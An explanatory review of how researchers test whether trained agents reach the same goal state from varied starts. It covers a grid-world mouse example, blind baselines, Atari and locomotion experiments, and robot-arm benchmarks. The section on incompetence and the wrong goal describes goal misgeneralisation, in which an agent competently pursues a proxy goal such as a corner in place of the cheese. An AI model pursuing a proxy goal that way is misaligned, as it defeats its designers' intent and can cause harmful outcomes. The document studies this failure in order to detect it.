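# Do Trained Agents Reach the Same Goal State from Different Starting Conditions?

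## What the test varies and what it measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a physics simulation of a robot arm. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over many attempts. An agent that becomes very good at this can still do badly in a slightly different situation. Researchers can test how far its skill extends by starting the trained agent in a place or layout it did not meet in training and checking whether it still brings the environment to the same end state.

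### States, episodes and a success rate

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) set out the usual formal model in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers test agents on Atari games. The agent begins in a state S₀. At each step t it takes an action Aₜ and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many agents see less than the full state (only a camera image, for example), so in practice the policy is the trained rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one run, from a reset to a natural end such as the loss of the last life in a game.

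Imitation learning trains a policy without rewards. The policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, typically of a person steering a robot by remote control, until it produces similar movements in similar situations. For example, Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, trained a policy on 40 recordings of people making a simulated two-armed robot lift a cube and hand it from one gripper to the other.

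Restarting an agent at will requires a sandbox environment, a simulated world whose state the experimenter can set, reset and read exactly. The start state is the full state of that world when an episode begins, including the positions of the agent and of objects. For example, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a set of robot tasks that begin from recorded failures, resets the robot's pose, the gripper, the objects and the surroundings in the simulator before each run. A goal state is a state, or a set of states, that counts as success. In a maze, it might be any state in which the mouse stands on the cheese. In robot and software tasks, a yes/no condition on the final state determines success.

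Start-state robustness is the share of start states, drawn from a stated set, from which the agent reaches the same goal state. For a policy π, a set D of start states and a set G of goal states, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\Pr(\text{the episode ends in } G \mid \text{start } s,\ \text{policy } \pi).$$

If neither the world nor the policy contains any randomness, each probability is 0 or 1 and the formula comes down to counting.

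The choice of D matters at least as much as the choice of policy, so calling an agent "robust" means little without specifying the range of starts. In Wang's cube task, the robot completed 89 to 95% of handovers when the cube started well inside the 20 by 20 cm square that the demonstrations covered, and 57% when it started in the outer quarter of that square. Outside the square, it succeeded at 2 of 338 positions. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) describes a robot policy that scored 97.6% on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and 49.7% on a variant that changes the robot's initial state.

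*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard than a success rate. It calls an agent robustly capable if it has an optimal policy for every shift in the distribution of the variables that make up its environment. An experimenter can only try a limited list of starting states, and the interesting ones are usually out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the designers set up training to produce. It also matters who has seen the list before the test. In *Encore* (2026), a language model wrote control programs for a robot arm and revised each one on 15 initial states. The experimenters then ran the frozen program once on 50 others that they had kept sealed.

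### Moving the start

A policy can have a start-state robustness of 100% without using any observations. Suppose a mouse starts in any cell of an open five-by-five grid, with a piece of cheese in the top-right corner. Each move shifts the mouse by one cell, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A policy that always moves right four times, then up four times, and then stops will reach the corner from all 25 cells. The mouse needs all eight moves from the bottom-left cell. From any other cell, the extra moves run into the outer walls and have no effect.

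Adding a barrier in column 3 across rows 1 to 4, counting rows from the bottom, leaves 21 free cells and makes the top row the only way across. The policy still succeeds from the eight cells to the right of the barrier and the five in the top row, or 13 of 21 (62%). From the other eight, it pushes against the barrier, goes up, and stops three moves short of the cheese. A policy that responds to its position, going up where the barrier is in the way and right where it is not, succeeds from all 21.

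The barrier exposes one particular blind sequence, not blindness in general. Four ups followed by four rights also ignores the world, yet it succeeds from all 21 cells. A barrier across row 3 in columns 1 to 4 would block that order instead, and no sequence of eight moves reaches the goal from every free cell of both layouts. Twelve moves are enough, though, because up four, right four, up four succeeds from all of them.

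The agent's success rate should therefore be compared with that of a blind baseline, a policy that receives no observations and runs from the same start states. Engineers call control without observations open-loop and control with observations closed-loop. Only the agent's success beyond the baseline is evidence that it responds to the world. As the twelve-move sequence shows, the baseline should be the best blind sequence that fits within the same time limit.

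Atari games supplied a large-scale version of the problem. The original console had no source of randomness and every game began in the same state, so a program could score well by memorising moves. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which stores histories of its actions and observations and follows the best history found so far. It relies on memorisation but isn't strictly blind. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points at the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. At Freeway it averaged only 1.1, against DQN's 32.2. The researchers then made the console ignore the new action and repeat the previous one a quarter of the time. The Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, while DQN's fell by about a tenth.

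Random starts alone would have been a weaker check. Machado and colleagues point out that Brute-like methods still perform well when the experimenter randomises only the opening of a game, since the rest stays predictable. Repeated actions are not a complete check either. In the open 5x5 grid, the blind mouse would still reach the goal three times in four from the bottom row, and more often from higher up, because the walls block many of the moves that would otherwise take it off course.

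One direct way to make a blind baseline for a learning agent is to withhold observations from the agent itself. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) did this with a robot arm. The comparison policy was implemented in the same way as the tested one, except that the part that picks the next type of movement received only the current time step number.

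Baselines that act without feedback can do surprisingly well. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) got respectable performance in five simulated locomotion environments from simple rhythmic joint motions. On LIBERO, a robot can get most of the score without feedback. Wang reached 70% by replaying the nearest recorded demonstration, compared with 92% for the full policy.

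### Moving the goal object

Even if the mouse beats every blind baseline, reaches the top-right corner from all 21 cells, and clearly reacts to the barrier, these results would not show that the cheese influences where it goes. As long as the cheese is in that corner, a policy that heads for the corner and a policy that heads for the cheese behave identically. Adding more starts will not distinguish them, because the same final states satisfy both goals.

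If the barrier stays in column 3 but the cheese moves to the bottom-left corner, the cheese-seeking policy now reaches it from each of the 20 other free cells. The corner-seeking policy still ends in the top-right corner from every start.

| Policy | Reaches cheese: open grid, cheese top right | Reaches cheese: barrier, cheese top right | Reaches cheese: barrier, cheese bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
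| Four rights, then four ups | 25 of 25 | 13 of 21 | 0 of 20 |
| Four ups, then four rights | 25 of 25 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 20 |
| Corner-seeking, responds to position | 25 of 25 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 20 |
| Cheese-seeking, responds to position | 25 of 25 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 20 |

Moving the agent's starting position tests whether it still arrives, but to find out what it was heading for, an experimenter can move the goal object. Moving the cheese also changes the start state, which includes the positions of objects, but it separates two goals that were in the same place throughout training. The intended goal is what the designer rewarded or demonstrated and wants the agent to pursue everywhere, in this case reaching the cheese. A proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Researchers call one generated layout of an environment a level,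 and a distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy scores badly on the intended goal.

The position of the cheese affects the results. If the cheese is in the centre of the open grid, a corner-seeking mouse that goes right before it goes up would run over it from two of the other 24 cells. Counting those runs as successes would overstate the mouse's tendency to seek cheese, so this test needs its own baseline that measures how often a policy that ignores the cheese reaches it by accident.

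*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a real experiment with a similar design. In the training environment, the goal was always in the top-right corner of a small grid, and the lava the agent had to avoid never moved. The policy was a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The rules were enough to solve that one layout, but reading them showed that the agent had not learned to go to the goal in general. To test for this, the experimenters built more levels with the goal in a random place and the lava in a different position.

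Benchmarks for robot arms have begun to test these changes separately. LIBERO-PRO, on which *Encore* reports its results, has one set of variations that moves objects and the fixtures they sit on, and another that changes the instruction and the end state that counts as success. Changing the instruction is not quite the same as moving the cheese, because the robot is given its new goal in words, whereas the mouse must have learned the right goal in training.

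### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint has proposed a definition of optimisation based on this kind of convergence. Under his definition, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system. So is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate, because it still ends at the same number if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

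Flint applies the definition to the whole system, mouse and maze together, and does not require any part of it to have intentions. In Flint's terms, the goal state is the target set, and start-state robustness measures how much of a proposed basin of attraction leads to that set. High start-state robustness is not enough to show that a system has a goal in the sense that matters for AI, because the ball in the valley is also highly robust and nobody would say it has one.

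*HELM* (2026), which adds a memory to robot policies for long tasks, includes a protocol for measuring something separate, persistence under disturbance. At a random boundary between two subtasks, the simulator either shifts an object by up to 5 cm along each axis or flips the state of the gripper, with no visual signal that anything has happened. The score is the fraction of disturbed episodes in which the robot completes the whole task.

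Moving the agent partway through a run can expose a failure that changing its starting cell does not. In the open grid, the blind mouse succeeds from all 25 cells. But if the tester puts it in the bottom-left corner after its sixth move, it makes its two remaining upward moves and stops in the left-hand column, short of the goal. A mouse that responds to its position heads for the goal again, if the time limit allows.

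One critic of Flint's definition has called the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance must converge anyway. That is right if the description of the state is complete. For the blind mouse, a complete description includes how many moves of the sequence it has already played. That count is zero at all 25 starts, so they don't include "bottom-left corner, six moves played". If the state is described by position alone, the mouse seems to have been disturbed within its basin and failed to converge, but including the count shows that the disturbance pushed it out of the basin.

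A more serious objection is that the verdict depends on how one draws the state space, which the definition does not specify. If we add ten lamps to the open grid that affect nothing and go out after the first move, there are 25,600 start states instead of 25. They all lead to a single target state, the mouse in the corner with every lamp off. The basin is now about a thousand times larger, but the mouse is no better at anything. One suggested repair is to insist on the simplest description of the system, but two observers may disagree about which is simplest.

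The objection weakens a success rate less than it weakens Flint's comparison of sizes. With lamps added to the grid that has the barrier, the policy of four rights and four ups still scores 62%, but over 21,504 starts. The lamps make the test seem broader than it is. A large number of start states is evidence of a demanding test only if the experimenter changed variables that could have made the agent fail.

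### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent that does not reach the intended goal from a new start may have failed in either of two ways. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes both. The policy may act incompetently out of distribution, which is usually called capability failure. Or it may competently advance a high-level goal other than the intended one, which is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

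Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a grid much like the one above. They consider a policy that solves a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. If the policy has only memorised the route, it gets stuck when the start moves, which is a capability failure. If it reliably goes to where the goal used to be, regardless of where the goal is now, it has misgeneralised. A robust policy reaches the goal wherever the start and the goal are. They also gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained neural networks, including an agent in a platform game that ran past a coin they had moved.

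Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is correct. This makes it different from a badly written reward, where the agent scores highly by doing something the designer did not want. An agent that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. They give two preconditions for misgeneralisation: training varied enough to produce skills that carry over, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Without varied training, the agent tends to memorise action sequences, which fail in new conditions.

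Capability failures and goal failures are both failures to generalise, but they differ in the harm they can do. An incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Ngo and colleagues add that a remedy for the first kind of failure can make the second worse. They consider a policy that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes earn reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the model of reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the policy better at planning towards the wrong outcomes.

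It is harder to tell the two apart from end states alone than the definitions suggest. When there is a barrier, the policy of four rights and four ups fails from eight cells, and all eight runs finish in the same cell, at the top of column 2. An observer who looked only at where episodes end might conclude that the mouse prefers that cell, when in fact it has run out of moves beside a wall. The word "competently" in the definition has to exclude such cases, and for that purpose Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether behaviour looks goal-directed. An easier check is to disturb the mouse on the way and see whether it corrects its course.

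Even when the competence is real, the experimenter's name for the proxy is a hypothesis. "Go to the top-right corner" and "go to column 5, row 5" fit the corner-seeking mouse equally well in every version of the grid so far, but in a seven-by-seven grid they refer to different cells.

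## Game and locomotion agents started from unfamiliar states

As the Brute showed, an agent can earn a high score by memorising a route when the start never varies and the world contains no randomness. A neural network can come to rely on such a route even if nobody intended it to. Researchers cannot detect this from its score, because the agent never leaves the states in which the route works.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many different starts it takes to prevent this. They trained agents on between 1 and 100 random seeds, numbers that each fix how a simulated episode begins, and tested them on 100 others. About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip up to a set height. Five were enough for Thrower, an arm that throws a ball into a box whose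 position also depends on the seed. When they added four decoy boxes, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 seeds.

They also replaced part of the reward with arbitrary values that stayed fixed for each seed. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart learned the arbitrary reward when it trained on one seed. With 100 seeds, there were too many arbitrary values to memorise, and the agent learned the true reward as long as any of it remained.

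Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2023 and used small networks trained on a single game or simulated body, so their failure rates may not hold for later agents.

### States that no policy could have reached

In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines and earns reward the first time it covers each segment. Touching any of five enemies ends the episode. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of the game and divided its valid states into three sets. On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches with more than negligible probability when it plays from the usual start. Off-policy states are those that this agent does not reach from that start but some other policy could. Unreachable states are allowed by the game's rules, but no policy can reach them from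 the usual start.

The third set uses unreachable states because they are certain to be new to the agent. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state could, with enough exploration, visit every reachable state during training. It would then play well from all the off-policy states without having generalised, and a tester who did not see the training could not rule this out.

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy starts in three ways:

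- For human starts, four people played 30 games each. The tested agent took over from states in 75 of the recordings, at nine points between step 100 and step 900.
- For agent swaps, a different trained agent played up to one of those points and then handed over.
- For k random actions, the tested agent played to that point itself and then made 10 or 20 random moves before resuming.

The unreachable states came from edits to the game before play began. The edits removed up to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments, or put the player in a random place.

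In the leading example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. Amidar has 88 segments, so the edit removed very little of the available reward and left the agent closer to finishing the level. Filled segments and random player positions hurt performance most overall. The agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the agent had covered one segment. Agents trained on these starts scored 77% and 90% of the baseline, so the starts are not hard in themselves. An agent trained with enemies missing scored only 14%, so a low score in that condition would be difficult to interpret.

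The agent also kept a running estimate of the reward still to come, which was always too high in off-policy and unreachable states. Starting each training episode with fifty random actions was the simplest change to training and the most effective. It almost doubled the reward from human starts and from all five kinds of unreachable state. Longer training made the agent slightly worse at unfamiliar starts.

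The agents in Breakout did much better. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) launched the ball at 72 angles, 5° apart, and found that a trained agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no agent could have scored, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. With a vertical launch, the agent sometimes kept the ball going straight up and down the middle and made no progress. Agents may have done better in Breakout than in Amidar because the edit doesn't last as long. One hit from the paddle probably puts the ball back on a familiar course, while a filled segment in Amidar stays filled.

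### Taking over from a stranger

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, applied agent swaps to simulated robots that learn to run. They started the tested agent from "controllable" states, which lie on some high-reward run with enough time left to continue, because a robot in a random pose may already be falling and unable to recover. To collect these states, they ran other well-trained agents 200 times each, kept each agent's best 100 runs, and sampled five states from each run. The tested agent took over in each state and passed if it kept going for a set number of steps. It failed if the simulator ended the episode first, usually because the robot had fallen over.

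They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots. The table gives failure rates for two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), when the stranger and the tested agent differed only in random seed.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, stranger's states | PPO, own states | PPO, stranger's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
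| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Agents trained against noisy observations still failed 75 to 89% of takeovers on Walker2d. Lan and colleagues saw that each agent held the robot's upper body in one fixed posture, and that postures differed even between agents trained by the same method. An agent that takes over has to move from the previous agent's posture to its own without losing its balance, which it has rarely practised.

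Their remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, gives the agent that practice by starting some training episodes from states it reached earlier. The procedure stores states from which the agent went on to earn high reward over the next 50 steps. To start one of these episodes, it draws several stored states and picks the one with the lowest estimate of future reward, on the assumption that a low estimate indicates an unfamiliar state. The estimates were more informative here than in Amidar. In Humanoid, they averaged 590 on the tested agent's own states. On states from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the tested agent succeeded and 103 where it failed.

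For SAC agents on Humanoid, the remedy cut the failure rate from other SAC agents' states from 38.0% to 5.8% without hurting performance from the usual start. Picking stored states at random lowered the rate only to 19.7%. Starting episodes from the states of 16 previously trained agents lowered it to 13.2% but took about 16 times as much training. Using just one such agent raised the rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's runs.

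After taking over from a stranger, the improved agents shifted from the stranger's posture to their own and kept running. This is close to convergence in Flint's sense, with the agent's habitual gait as the target set. However, Lan and colleagues judged the change in posture by eye, and the failure rates would be the same even if each start had led to a different stable gait.

### Narrow and broad starts

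Another way to vary the start is to draw random joint angles, as Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) did in *Learning to Locomote*. Their parameter κ sets the fraction of each joint's range from which the starting angle is drawn. At κ = 0 the robot always starts in almost the same pose, as in the standard benchmarks, and at κ = 1 each joint can start at any angle within its limits. They trained some policies on narrow starts and others on broad starts, then tested the narrow-start policies on broad starts. The table gives average total reward.

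| Robot | κ in the broad test | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, broad test | Broad training, broad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 2,300 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 2,300 | 397 | 995 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

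The last column is needed because broad starts are harder for any policy. Even a Walker2D agent trained on the full range of joint angles earned only 585 when started from that range, and some of those poses may be impossible to recover from. At κ = 0.3, this difficulty explains little of the narrowly trained agent's 74% loss of its usual reward, since the broadly trained agent lost only 4%.

HalfCheetah is the exception, since narrow training did slightly better than broad training even on the broad test. Reda and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah and Ant are stable once they drop to the ground, so they soon settle into similar states wherever they started. If so, the body's stability produces part of the convergence before the policy has to do anything, much as the valley does for Flint's ball. Stability cannot be the full explanation, because the narrowly trained Ant still lost about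 half its reward.

With broad starts, most of the robots learned more slowly and reached a lower final reward. The agent has to learn from very different parts of the state space at once, and early on it can do little in any of them.

### Growing the starts outward from the goal

Training from varied starts is hardest in tasks that give a reward only on success, because from most starts an untrained agent never succeeds. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training backwards, beginning with starts near the goal and gradually moving them farther away. In two of their tasks, a simulated arm had to fit a ring over a peg or insert and turn a key. The arms learned by trial and error, unlike robots that copy human demonstrations.

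The procedure begins with one state in which the task is already complete. It reaches nearby states through short bursts of random movement and trains the agent to return to the goal from them. It then keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, makes random movements from those, and repeats. It drops starts the agent has mastered, except for a sample kept so that the agent does not forget them, and the new starts move farther from the goal. Random movements are safer than random joint angles, which could place the arm inside the peg. The method needs a task that can be undone, because otherwise random movement from the goal would never lead back to the ordinary starts.

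An episode earns 1 if the agent reaches the goal region within the time limit and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the agent's start-state robustness. Agents trained from the whole range of starts at once scored about 10% on the ring test and 2% on the key test, and succeeded only from starts very close to the goal. In the ring test, the hole was already over the peg in 5,660 of 39,530 starts (14%), so an agent could score 10% without being able to put a ring on a peg. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum also succeeded from many distant starts.

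Some agents trained from starting positions sampled uniformly across a maze learned to reach the goal from only one side. Florensa and colleagues explain that few early runs succeed, and if they all come from the same side, training pushes the policy to move in the direction those runs took, wherever the agent starts. Such an agent can move well, but it has learned a direction to travel rather than where the goal is.

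### Leaving out the resets

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, widened the range of starting states by resetting the agent less often. Ordinary training returns the agent to its usual start every few hundred or thousand steps, but they reset it only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. An agent that had moved a mug to its target therefore had to move the mug away before it could practise again.

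They then tested the final policies on the mug task from uniformly random starts. The two methods designed for training without resets lost 2% and 14.3% of their performance, while ordinary training with frequent resets lost 37.4%. The reward depends only on whether the mug is at its target, so these figures also measure the end state. However, this is only one task, and the policy trained with resets was already the weakest of the three from the usual starts. On a harder peg-insertion task, the methods without resets succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, compared with 100% with resets. Without resets, the peg tended to get stuck around the goal box, and the agent got little useful practice.

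### Restarting an agent in another room

A more recent test shows that training can make an agent more dependent on its starting state. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, used BabyAI and MiniGrid, grid worlds of connected rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They began with a policy trained on expert demonstrations and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction. They then found every room that the original policy visited in 100 varied runs and restarted the agent from ten random states in each room. The layout and instruction stayed the same, and the task remained solvable.

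The table gives the success rate from the usual starts, followed by the rate after restarting.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% → 30.2% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
| Pickup | 21.4% → 15.2% | 33.4% → 12.5% | 63.2% → 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% → 20.0% | 32.2% → 16.6% | 47.0% → 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% → 23.8% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 45.2% → 34.3% |
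| Four Rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 92.4% → 88.7% |

Fine-tuning with PPO improved on the original policy from the usual starts in all five tasks, but did worse than it from the new starts in four of them. The original policy lost little from the new starts and gained on Bosslevel, so those starts are not much harder in themselves. Fine-tuning had evidently concentrated the agent on routes that worked from the usual starts. In Four Rooms, testing only from the usual starts would have shown a rise from 70% to 89%.

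Polychromic PPO scores runs in groups, rewarding each group for visiting different sets of rooms as well as for succeeding. It also restarts the agent from intermediate states during training. Hamid and colleagues made both changes to ordinary PPO together, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from rewarding variety and how much from the extra starts.

### What a score leaves out

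The ring, mug and grid-world tests measure whether the agent reached a goal state. The Amidar, Thrower and joint-angle tests measure reward, and the relay test measures whether the robot stayed upright. A running robot has no end state to compare, because its task is to keep running. Whether a humanoid falls over is a test of its capability.

Even a success rate doesn't show how the other runs failed. PPO's failures in Four Rooms could include agents stuck against a wall and agents that walked competently to the wrong place, and both would lower the rate equally. In Amidar, the agent's standing still suggested incompetence, rather than its score. Restarts alone also can't show whether an agent is seeking a goal or the place where the goal usually is, as with the mouse and the corner.

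Tosch and colleagues ran one test of what agents were aiming at. Earlier researchers had claimed that Breakout agents use tunnelling, a strategy in which the player clears a column of bricks so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many more. If agents do this deliberately, they should aim for a column with only one brick left. The experimenters made each brick in turn the last one in its column and timed how long the agents took to hit it. The agents cleared one central column very quickly, and took a little longer to clear the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left. The other bricks all took about the same time, and the agents sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

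## Robot arms trained by imitation when the scene is rearranged

The agents in Amidar and Breakout learned by trial and error, so their training included the results of their own mistakes. A policy trained by imitation learns only from recordings of someone who already knew how to do the task. Such demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

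### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy is trained on recordings of a person steering a robot's hand straight to a bottle. If the hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera image no longer quite matches any in the recordings, and the policy's next movement is a little less reliable. That movement may carry the hand further from anything in the recordings, where the policy is even less reliable, a process researchers call compounding error.

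Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical worst-case analysis in 2010. Suppose that, in the states the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability at most ε at each step. In the worst case, a single wrong action takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover, and it wastes every step from then on. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. Over an episode of T steps, the expected number of wasted steps is therefore at most

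$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

The total error can grow with the square of the episode's length because a longer episode gives the arm more chances to make a mistake and more steps to perform badly after making one.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed a year later that an expert can reduce this to linear growth by labelling the learner's own states. The learner attempts the task, the expert marks the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those labels too. The error rate ε is now measured on states the learner itself reaches. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with at most u extra steps, the expected loss is at most uεT.

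With one wrong action in a thousand, the arm wastes about 5 steps in the worst case in an episode of 100 steps, 20 in an episode of 200 and 80 in an episode of 400. If a mistake takes u = 5 steps to undo, the linear bound at the same error rate is 0.5, 1 and 2 wasted steps. This improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If the hand knocks the bottle off the table, u is as large as the number of steps left in the episode.

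Both bounds assume that test episodes begin the same way as training episodes. Rearranging the scene can start the policy in a state the recordings don't cover, and an error rate measured in familiar states then doesn't limit how badly the policy can perform. The recordings offer no further help, whereas an agent with a live demonstrator can follow the demonstrator during the test.

### Fifty demonstrations of one layout

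The LIBERO benchmark contains 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Researchers usually report results on 40 of them, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task has a written instruction, such as to put the salad dressing in the basket. An episode succeeds if the simulated scene meets the task's yes/no condition before time runs out. The standard test runs each of these 40 tasks 50 times, for 2,000 episodes in total.

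Most policies tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA usually starts as a network trained on images and text, which developers then train further on robot demonstrations. It receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs arm movements.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test layouts shift the objects by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a recorded movement, as Wang's replay baseline did.

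### Which changes cause the collapse

LIBERO-PRO starts from LIBERO's tasks and changes one thing at a time, by restyling the objects, rewording the instruction, moving the task to a different table, swapping objects' positions, or setting a different task. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. The table gives their success rates, averaged over the four suites, using figures that Singh and Kanjilal copied from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

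| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects restyled | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Different table | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects exchange positions | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks fall to zero or nearly zero when the objects swap positions or the task changes. Changing appearances or rewording instructions does little harm, but these changes leave the object positions and the task the same, so a recorded movement still works. A single score averaged over all the changes hides these failures. OpenVLA scores 52% overall, although it solved none of the episodes with swapped objects or a new task.

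The scores of zero for a different task are less reliable than those for exchanged positions. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test programs take the instruction from the name of the task's file, which LIBERO-PRO does not change. A policy tested this way receives the old instruction but is marked as failing if it does not do the new task. The researchers could not establish which leaderboard entries this affects. In an independent rerun of π0.5, posted in an online discussion and not peer-reviewed, success on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once the model received the new instruction. The same programs would also make the rewording test meaningless, since the policy would never receive the new wording.

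Zhou and colleagues also describe a task in which the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the hand closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they moved an object, the hand went to where the object had been. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly altered the movement.

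### Moving the arm and moving the objects

LIBERO-PRO does not change the arm's starting pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the arm and to the object layout separately, along with five other kinds of change such as camera angle and lighting. It altered the arm's starting joint angles. It changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects, or by moving and turning the target object while keeping the instruction valid.

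Changing the arm's pose lowered the ten models' scores by 45 to 88 percentage points, and changing the layout lowered them by 15 to 61. Only UniVLA lost more from the layout change. The layout scores are much higher than LIBERO-PRO's zeros partly because they combine two changes of unequal difficulty. Adding extra objects made little difference to five of the models, whereas moving the target hurt performance badly. A model can therefore get a respectable layout score from episodes in which the target never moved.

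Further training on varied scenes helped far more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, on more than 20,000 additional successful runs. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera angles, but only from 22% to 30% with new arm poses.

Scores from 2026 are higher. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAM, a family of policies that also learn to predict features of later camera images during training. It tests JAM and an earlier model, FastWAM, on 1,506 of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for another recent model, ABot-M0, on the full set.

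| Model | Unchanged LIBERO | New arm pose | New object layout | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 3.5% | 28.5% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.0% | 68.9% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 31.9% | 74.2% | Fei and colleagues |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 46.2% | 31.9% | Fei and colleagues |
| FastWAM | 97.0% | 50.3% | 67.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| JAM, built on a video model | 98.2% | 68.0% | 81.4% | Yu and colleagues, own model |
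| JAM, built on a vision-language model | 96.6% | 61.4% | 84.5% | Yu and colleagues, own model |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% | *RoboSeed* |

OpenVLA scores 76.5% on unchanged LIBERO, lower than its LIBERO-PRO scores with restyled objects, so its absolute scores are not comparable between the two benchmarks. The pattern is clearer within LIBERO-Plus, where the best of these models on unchanged LIBERO fails in about a third of the episodes that start with the arm in a new pose. *RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change also differ in difficulty, so a low score for arm poses does not by itself show that a model is worse at that skill.

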